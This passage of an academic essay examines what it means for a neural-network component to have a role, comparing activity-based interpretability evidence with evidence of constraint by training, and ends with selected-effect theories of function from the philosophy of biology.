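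Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a circuit the model uses to continue numbered lists, which included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, because the search kept only components that affected the final output. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target. He found features in layer 0 that respond to particular numbers, features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences. The original criterion had excluded these features, which explain how the model computes what comes next.

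Mueller recommends keeping counterfactual tests but extending them by removing components in combination, using more varied inputs, and activating components where they are normally silent as well as silencing them where they are active. Testing every combination in a large model is impossible, so he suggests searches that add one component at a time. He also concedes that nobody has yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, and then each one makes a measurable difference by itself. Preemption is well documented, but it is also easier to find, since a researcher can remove the known causes and see what takes their place.

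The objection is therefore mostly about how thoroughly researchers test, and the activity view can accommodate it. But they then have to choose whether "what a component does" includes what it would do in other circumstances. A Backup Name Mover's role is of this kind, since the head contributes little to the answer while the Name Movers are present. Anyone who includes such behavior has to specify the circumstances, because almost any component would do something if enough of the network around it changed.

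### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious difficulty in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough to list and check all the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

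Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such algorithms that a network of this depth could in principle implement. They are different explanations because they involve different intermediate steps, and a researcher would like to know which one the network uses.

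They tried both common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible part of the network separately and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, with each neuron's gate consistent with the gates assigned to the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

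A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will say the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say it computes AND. Both descriptions fit every measurement of the neuron, and each can be a step in a correct algorithm for XOR.

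The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training the networks on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because fewer explanations fit a network that computes more functions.

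These networks are very small, and XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. Méloux and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 that worked. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They don't claim the same result for large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. There is already some reason for concern in GPT-2 small, where a 13-head circuit and a 26-head circuit both reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the indirect-object task.

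Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if other explanations would serve equally well. They cite a dispute over a popular method of interchange intervention. Critics argued that the method could produce its effects through pathways that are normally dormant, and so misdescribe the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. For readers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because many were equally simple in their experiments.

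The pragmatic reply is reasonable for an engineer, and it weakens the activity view less than it might seem to, because the ambiguity mainly affects claims that a component carries out a particular step of a particular algorithm. The statement "this head raises the logit of whichever name it attends to" describes a measured relation between the head's input and output, and it remains true under any interpretation of the whole circuit. The claim "this head performs the third step, outputting the remaining name" is open to the objection, because the same measurements might fit a different algorithm in which the head performs a different step. A defender of the activity view can accept this, as Cummins accepts that functions are relative to a chosen capacity and analysis. But then a component may have several equally good role descriptions, and more evidence of the same kind may not show which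 of them, if any, explains why the component is there.

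## The case for constraint: a role must be held in place by training

On the constraint view, a researcher who credits a component with a role needs evidence of how the component arose or what keeps it there. Evidence that it has an effect is not enough, because a finished network may contain parts that were useful only early in training and parts that training produced only as by-products. Such parts can respond to inputs and change outputs just as useful ones do. The view is close to the selected-effect account of function, with training in place of natural selection.

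Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. Its opening example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Because the nesting bird fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than her own, Europeans believed for centuries that the egg honoured her by giving her a chance to show hospitality. They had observed the feeding correctly, but without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, they could hardly tell that it was exploiting her.

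Evolutionary biology suggests several explanations for a structure found in a trained model. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been needed for something that developed later, as an earlier sensitivity to light was needed for complex eyes. It may compete with another structure, so that doing more of one thing makes the model do less of another. Or it may be a side effect, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. She also gives a reason to expect vestiges in language models. Early in training, these models behave much like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they pick up other linguistic patterns later, so components that served the early stage may outlast it.

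She recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. She had done this herself after her coauthors trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The clusters looked like different endpoints of training, but one might have been only a stage that slower runs had yet to leave. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

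In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most interpretability researchers study what a model computes and neglect why the computation developed. One of their examples is the class-selective neuron, which responds to one category of image and which later work found to be a harmful remnant of early training. They also cite studies in which two popular methods gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. The methods were saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features. These studies amount to Eddy's control, and they cast doubt on what the two methods seem to show about trained networks.

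Neither work defines "role" or dismisses activity-based evidence. Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, but she says that causal claims need interventions, however closely one has observed training. The thesis that a component has no role without evidence of constraint is stronger than any claim in either work, but it follows naturally from their argument if a role is what a component does for the network.

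### Sensitivity of the loss

The most direct evidence that something holds a component in place is that the loss rises when its weights change. It is tempting to measure this by the slope of the loss, but at the end of training the slope is uninformative. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule by which training changes the weights:

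new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. When the gradient reaches zero, the weights stop moving. Simon and colleagues compare this to a physical system that settles into equilibrium. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or on a flat table, because the slope is zero in both places, but only the bowl pushes it back when somebody moves it.

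Component Q from the earlier example illustrates the bowl. Q raises A's logit in the first context and lowers it by the same amount in the second. Suppose the text is now less predictable, so that A follows the first context and B follows the second, each 73.1 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when Q's strength is 1, because the more likely token then gets its true probability, 0.731.

| Q's strength | Mean loss (nats) | Rise above the minimum |
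|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.583 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.083 |

The slope at strength 1 is zero because opposing pressures cancel on average. The likelier token appears with probability 0.731 and pushes the strength up with a force of 0.269, while the other token appears with probability 0.269 and pushes it down with a force of 0.731. A component whose output nothing else in the network reads also has a slope of zero, but its strength has no effect on the loss, so no token pushes it in either direction.

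The two components differ in curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 for Q and 0 for the idle component. If Q's strength changes by a small amount d, the loss rises by about ½ × 0.197 × d². For a whole network, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights.

Curvature can still miss constraint. If the loss near a minimum is w⁴, where w is the distance from the best value of a weight, the curvature at the bottom is zero, yet the loss rises on both sides. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, avoids this problem by measuring volume. Let w* be the trained weights, and let vol(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. The coefficient is

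λ(w*) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)], as t approaches 0.

It is the number of extra bits of precision that the weights need if the remaining excess loss is to fall by half. Some simple cases show what it registers:

| Loss above the minimum | vol(t) is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for any w | a constant | 0 |
| w⁴ | t^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w² | t^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100w² | t^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² (two weights) | t | 1 |

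The coefficient is the same for w² and 100w², although the second loss rises a hundred times as fast. It therefore measures how much the data determine about a component's weights, not how much worse the model would perform without the component. A simple component can have a low coefficient even if the whole model depends on it.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this measure to single components. In their refined version, only the weights of one attention head vary while the rest of the network stays fixed, and the researcher may compute the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training data. Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a language model, so they estimate the coefficient as

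λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of text samples and β is a scaling factor. The nearby weights come from a random walk that starts at w*. At each step, the gradient steers the walk towards low loss, and another term pulls it back towards w* like a spring.

They applied this to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no layers of neurons. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and later diverged. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shapes of these curves, the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned by other means, including attention patterns and ablations. Heads that carry out simple algorithms, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket, ended with low coefficients. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common word sequences had the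 highest coefficients.

The coefficients also depend on the text used to measure them. Two second-layer heads that both continue repeated sequences finished training with nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text. On computer code, one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then collected the places where ablating each head did the most damage, and found more punctuation and special characters in the list for the head with the higher coefficient. They had therefore been able to predict something about what the head does from a measurement based only on the loss.

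The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. The estimate assumes that the weights lie at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training, when many of the measurements are made. Nobody knows the true value in a language model, so they trust the ordering of the heads more than the numbers. They also say that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, without the curves over the whole of training.

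### Training history

Checkpoints alone show only correlation, since two things can develop at the same time without either depending on the other. A stronger test is to change when a structure develops, or prevent it from developing, and see what else changes.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may attend from a noun to the adjective that describes it, and another from a verb to its object. They call this syntactic attention structure, and score it by how often the heads' attention identifies a word's correct grammatical partner. They test the model's grasp of grammar separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical.

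In each of three training runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly at about the same point, during a steep fall in the loss. Grammatical accuracy jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the accuracy depended on the attention, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

This λ is a constant the researchers choose, unrelated to the learning coefficient. A positive value penalises syntactic attention and so suppresses it, and a negative value promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows:

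| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Language-understanding score | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention removed the jump in grammatical accuracy, so models usually seem to acquire grammar through syntactic attention. It isn't the only way, since the suppressed models still reached 0.67, and guessing would score 0.50. The promoted models had plenty of syntactic attention and normal grammatical accuracy, but they predicted hidden words worse than any of the others.

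Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with some other useful strategy. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped steeply at around 6,000 steps, well before syntactic attention would normally have appeared. Models released from suppression before that point did slightly better than ordinary ones, although the advantage disappeared in longer runs. After prolonged suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came. The worst time to lift suppression was during the early drop in loss.

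These experiments are better evidence than a checkpoint survey, but the penalty applies to attention between related words for any purpose, and such words are often the most informative ones in a sentence. Some of the damage may come from losing that information rather than from lacking specialised heads. Another difficulty is that, across ordinary training runs, models with more syntactic attention did not perform better.

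Chen and colleagues argue that ablating the heads of a finished model can mislead, although it takes much less compute. A structure may become useless after the rest of the network has adapted to it, and removing it would still cause damage. Suppose that A and B are equally likely in some context. An old component adds 1 to A's logit, and a newer one subtracts 1 to cancel it. Together they have no effect, and the loss is 0.693 nats. If a researcher ablates only the old component, the newer one's −1 remains, and the average loss rises to (1.313 + 0.313)/2 = 0.813. The old component's measured helpfulness is therefore 0.120, although removing both components would not change the loss.

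Checkpoints could reveal such a history by showing the old component at work before the newer one formed, whereas a researcher measuring loss on the final weights could detect it only by removing both components together.

### Reuse across tasks

When a component contributes to several tasks, all of them constrain it during training, because changing it would raise the loss on more than one kind of text. Reuse also makes it less likely that the component's role is an artefact of one set of prompts. Researchers had found the indirect-object circuit using a single type of sentence, so it was an open question whether its components were reused in other tasks.

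Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared that task with one about colours. The prompt gives a solved example to show the format, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does poorly on this, so they used the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and first found the indirect-object circuit there. It was largely the same, with one notable difference. A Negative Name Mover in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its logit. This helps directly with the task, whereas the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small do not.

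Path patching on the colour task revealed a similar circuit, in which some heads detect that the object in the question has occurred before and others copy a colour to the output. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for either task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both. Random sets of the same sizes, 29 and 28 of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads, would share about two. Of the other seven heads, four (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) mattered only for names. The remaining three mattered only for colours, where they collect information about which object the question concerns.

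Chance is a weak baseline for this overlap, because some heads might be important for almost any task. A better comparison is the circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given one. Merullo and colleagues say that it shares essentially no heads or steps with the indirect-object circuit in that model. They also admit that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and the 78 percent figure depends on the threshold for counting a head as important.

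The inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, show that a component's activity in both tasks isn't enough to establish its role. In the colour task they attended to the colour words but spread their signal over correct and incorrect colours alike. Replacing their outputs improved the model's logit difference by about 1 to 3 percent, so the heads had slightly hindered the model.

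Merullo and colleagues then forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. The model's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, with no new errors. Forcing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 percent, and forcing only the negative mover gave 78.1 percent. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so these gains don't show that the model could have done so well by itself. The response of the copying heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in both tasks, even though the model uses it well in only one.

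*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from existing studies that reuse can occur, but that we should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Its own experiments compare symbolic and verbal versions of a problem and find partial reuse. But both versions end in a yes or no, so the overlap might lie in how the model produces its answer rather than in how it weighs the evidence. A similar doubt applies to the name and colour tasks, which both end by copying a word from the prompt. Their shared copying heads are therefore less surprising than the shared steps before them.

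### Convergence across training runs

If networks that start from different random weights develop the same component, then the data, the architecture or the training method probably favours it, rather than it arising by accident in one run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this for single neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

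They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron with the most closely correlated activations in each of the other four, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, calculated in the same way but with the neurons in each layer of the other models replaced by random mixtures of that layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, but noted that this threshold was arbitrary.

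In the first model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret, such as one that activates when the previous token contains a comma and another that activates in medical text.

Universal neurons also tended to have large weights. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign of importance because the models were trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under weight decay, a weight can stay large only if fitting the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Universality and large weights are therefore two kinds of constraint evidence that agree here. A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), adds two more by reporting that over 80 percent of universal neurons remain universal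 at later checkpoints and that ablating universal neurons significantly raises the loss.

The other 98 or 99 percent of neurons could still have roles. Separately trained networks may represent the same information but divide it differently among their neurons, in which case no single neuron would have a close match. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish convergence in networks' outputs, in the steps they follow, in the information they hold, and in the jobs their individual parts do. Their experiment tests only the last, which is the most demanding. Biderman and colleagues argue that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same from run to run, partly because the particular neurons in a circuit can change even during one run.

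Convergence across seeds also doesn't show that a structure is useful. A structure that recurs must have a common cause, but its usefulness to the model need not be that cause. For example, if every run passes through the same early stage, every run may keep the same structures left over from it.

### Building constraint into the analysis or the model

The evidence so far concerns components that researchers chose in advance, usually attention heads or neurons. But a network's real working parts may not match these units, so one line of research uses a kind of constraint to identify the parts.

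*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The method splits each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

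Many such sums are possible, so the method searches for one that meets several conditions. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder that the method tracks separately. Each input should require as few subcomponents as possible, and each subcomponent should be as simple as possible. Removing any combination of the subcomponents that an input doesn't require must leave the output unchanged.

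The last condition is much stricter than removing all the unnecessary subcomponents at once. Ten unnecessary subcomponents give 1,024 combinations to check, and partial removals make the number infinite. Braun and colleagues train a second network to estimate the importance of every subcomponent for each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. They may then multiply the subcomponent by any number from g to 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. They test some combinations at random and choose others adversarially, by searching for the permitted combination that changes the output most.

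This answers part of Mueller's complaint about ablating one component at a time. Braun and colleagues would count both the old component and the newer one that cancels it as important on that input, because removing either alone does harm, even though removing both does not. A defender of the constraint view who regards the pair as a useless leftover would disagree.

A more basic difference is that the constraint here comes from the researchers' criteria for a good decomposition, not from the loss that the model was trained to reduce. The method preserves the model's outputs whether or not they are correct. Component P promotes A everywhere and makes predictions worse on average, but it changes the output as much as Q does, so the method would treat it as equally necessary. The method identifies what the model's behaviour depends on, and a further test would have to determine whether that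 behaviour is useful.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They report that the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the units that rival methods find, and that the method reproduced the model's output as accurately as those methods with fewer active parts. In a proof of concept, they used the results to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

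OpenAI researchers took the other approach and changed how the model is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after every update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A connection stays in such a model only while its weight is among the largest in its matrix, which leaves less room for connections that do nothing.

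To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below a target, usually 0.15 nats, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks by construction. They were also necessary, because ablating them while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

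One task is to close a string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels that carry information) and 9 connections. An early layer has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive or negative depending on whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the network, including those nine, so a researcher can nearly list everything else they might do.

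Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit alone that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did fail in this way.

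For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes these circuits simpler but the model's predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The results apply directly only to models trained this way. Early experiments link a sparse model to an ordinary one by translating activations between them, but a clean circuit in the sparse model is not yet evidence that the ordinary model contains the same one.

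### What a model relies on and what it merely contains

The best argument for the constraint view is that a network contains much more structure than it benefits from, and measurements of activity do not distinguish the beneficial structure from the rest. The inhibition heads in the colour task attend to sensible words and write a signal that other heads can use. An accurate description of their activity would suggest that they help the model answer, and only a comparison with the right answers shows that they do not. Likewise, someone who examined the BERT models with promoted syntactic attention would find plenty of this structure and might well mistake it for a strength.

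Defenders of the constraint view can answer the argument that a component's history can't matter once the weights are fixed. If a trained network and a random one have identical weights, changing those weights affects the loss in the same way in both. Evidence about what holds a component in place now therefore supports the same conclusions about both networks, although only the trained one also has evidence about how the component arose. Someone who wants to know what a model relies on can use the present evidence and check it against the history, mainly in cases like the old component and its canceller. The history is essential only for explaining why the component exists.

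Unlike a description of a component's activity, evidence of present constraint also helps predict how further training will change the component. In the less predictable version of the two-token example, doubling Q's strength makes the slope of the loss 0.881 − 0.731 = +0.150, so if training resumes on the same text, gradient descent brings the strength back down towards 1. Ablating Q by setting its strength to 0 makes the slope 0.5 − 0.731 = −0.231, so training builds Q up again. P would shrink to nothing from any starting strength, and an idle component would stay at its starting strength or slowly fade under weight decay.

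## Whether training is selection in the sense that gives parts functions

Training changes components according to their effect on the loss, but many processes that nobody calls selection also preserve things because of their effects. A component of a trained network can have a selected-effect function only if training differs from those processes in a way that makes it selection.

### Functions without reproduction

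Wright's 1973 definition of function required only that a thing be there because of what it does, and did not mention selection. Garson (2012) recounts in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* why this definition proved too broad. Suppose a hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, so by Wright's definition, knocking them out is its function. Neander and Millikan excluded such cases by requiring that selection favour the thing over some alternative. The leak does not meet this requirement, because no alternative lost out to it by failing to knock anyone out.

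Millikan also required something like reproduction, which would rule out the parts of a single network. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) drops this requirement. It defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Garson's main example is the brain, where synapses, the connections between neurons, have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. He holds that synapses can thereby acquire functions within one lifetime, including some too recent for evolution to have produced, such as recognising written words. Weights do not reproduce either, so this version of the selected-effect account is the most promising for neural networks.

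Whether selection gives parts functions depends largely on what counts as a population. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first answered this counterexample by saying that the rocks are not a population, because they do not affect one another's survival. Critics then described rocks that do, because they grind together in a pile or collide as they roll down a mountain. In 2024, Garson revised the definition to require that the members of a population be of the same type and that each affect the others' survival or reproduction by using a resource that they all use. Colliding rocks have no such resource. Synapses may have one, since there is some evidence that they compete for a chemical that the receiving neuron supplies in limited amounts. Garson's theory is about biological functions, so applying it to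 artificial networks extends it.

### The case for calling it selection

In its plain form, gradient descent gives each weight a final value of

final value = starting value − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Here η is the step size, T is the number of steps, and each g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight at one step. So apart from its starting value, the weight has its value because of how changes to it would have affected the loss. This is close to what Wright required, and anyone who saves the slopes can check it.

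In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply the selected-effect account to language models because they want to know whether these models represent the world, and on some theories a state represents something only if it has a suitable function. They argue that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss, because training tends to retain configurations that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

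They are probably right that selection does not require random variants, and Garson agrees. But their reason would also apply to a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which moves steadily towards a minimum without this giving any of its parts a function. The marble lacks the set of rivals that Garson's theory requires.

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that a model's features can be rivals, like species competing for a niche in an ecosystem. He also compares features to genes in an organism. If two circuits compute similar features and one does it better, he expects the other to be gradually "starved of positive gradient" until a different circuit takes over its neurons. He calls the piece a rough note, describes himself as a layman in biology, and reports no experiment that tests the idea.

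A calculation shows that such competition can happen, and under what conditions. Suppose two components do the same job as Q in the earlier two-token example, each raising the right token's logit. Each unit of strength adds 1 to that logit for the better component and 0.8 for the worse one. Let g be the probability that the model gives to the wrong token, which equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to the right token's logit. Weight decay shrinks each weight towards zero at a rate of c times its value.

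If each component's strength is a single weight, it changes at the rate

(effect per unit × g) − (c × strength).

Both components survive in this case, and the worse one ends at four fifths of the better one's strength. In a real network, however, a component's strength usually depends on one weight that reads a signal multiplied by another that writes the result. When these two weights are equal, the component's strength changes at the rate

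2 × strength × (effect per unit × g − c).

Biologists use equations of this form for competing populations, because a population's growth is proportional to its present size. With c = 0.1, the better component grows until g falls to 0.1. At that point the worse component changes at a rate of 2 × (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1) = −0.04 per unit of strength, so it shrinks towards zero. Both components depend on a limited resource, the remaining error, and the better one leaves too little of it to sustain the other.

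This fits Garson's revised definition reasonably well if error counts as a resource. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues fit it more clearly, because a weight in them could stay nonzero only if another was set to zero.

### Strengthening without rivals

Most weights in an ordinary network may have no rival in this sense. Garson contrasts neural selection with neural construction, in which activity leads the brain to form or strengthen connections as it needs them, without eliminating others. The best-known rule of this kind is the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire. Such a connection exists partly because of what it does, but Garson denies that this alone gives it a function, since nearly every connection that depends on activity would then have one. A component that gradient descent strengthens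 in isolation, like Q in the original example, resembles a constructed synapse more than a selected one.

Neuroscientists have a way to tell the two apart. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months of life, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. The covered eye lost its connections because the open eye was active, and not just from disuse, since kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly normal connections from both eyes. The equivalent test for a network is to hold one component at zero throughout training and see whether another grows more. In the calculation above, the worse component would then grow until the model gave the right token a probability of 0.875, compared with 0.9 when the better component grows instead. Chen and colleagues' experiment on BERT comes closest to a real case, since suppressing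 syntactic attention seemed to let a competing strategy develop early.

The lack of a population also affects what selection could explain. Garson doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes. In his view, it explains why stripes are common among zebras, while inheritance and development explain the individual's stripes. Interpretability researchers usually ask about an individual, such as one attention head in one model. The sum of slopes explains that individual more directly than selection could, but the explanation resembles an account of how an animal grew or learned.

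Even when components compete, the loss alone does not determine which of them survive. In the calculation, weight decay eliminates the worse component, which would never shrink without it. If the two components were equally good, the ratio between their strengths would stay constant, so the one with the larger starting weights would remain larger only because of initialisation, the random choice of those weights.

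Credit is also hard to assign when several operations use the same weight. Suppose that increasing a weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.20 on 60 percent of tokens, where it helps to match brackets, and raises it at a rate of 0.25 on the other 40 percent, where it interferes with something else. The average slope is

0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.02,

so training increases the weight slightly, although it does harm on two tokens in five. Researchers can separate the slopes by type of text, which evolutionary biologists cannot do with past selection, so the difficulty is partly practical. But each slope also depends on the values of all the other weights at that moment. An effect that explains a weight's growth early in training may have disappeared by the end.

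Millikan holds that a thing can derive a function from the mechanism that made it, so a component could have a function even if we can't find rivals it was selected over. If a chameleon produces a colour pattern that no chameleon has had before, the pattern still has the function of camouflage, because that is the function of the skin mechanism that produced it. Engineers use gradient descent because it produces networks with low loss, so one could argue that every component it builds has the derived function of lowering the loss. This position is coherent, but it gives the components for brackets, names and dates the same function, and interpretability researchers want to know how those components differ. Garson adds that it is often unclear which mechanism a structure derives its function from. For example, the brain area for reading might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising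 shapes or from a mechanism for communication.

### What training selects for

If training is selection in some cases, we still have to say what it selected each component for, and several descriptions may fit the same history. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this objection against selected-effect theories of representation. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at other small, dark things that move. If nearly all such things in its ancestors' surroundings were flies, the history of which frogs survived fits both the description of their visual system as detecting flies and the description of it as detecting small, dark, moving things.

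The choice of description determines what counts as a mistake. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes the function of the frog's system as catching flies, so a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt. Goldstein and Levinstein report Neander's view that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects. On that view, a toad that snaps at moving dirt has perceived it correctly but been unlucky.

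In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask the corresponding question about AI models, namely what would make an internal state represent cats and not cat-shaped things. The problem also arises for an attention head that copies names. If every capitalised word that the head copied during training had been a name, the slopes would have been identical whether its job was to copy names or capitalised words. Researchers can search the training data for examples that separate the two descriptions, such as capitalised words that are not names, and measure the slope there. If the data contain no such examples, nothing in the head's history favours one description over the other. Testing the finished head on new text would show what it does with capitalised words that are not names, but not what training selected it to do.

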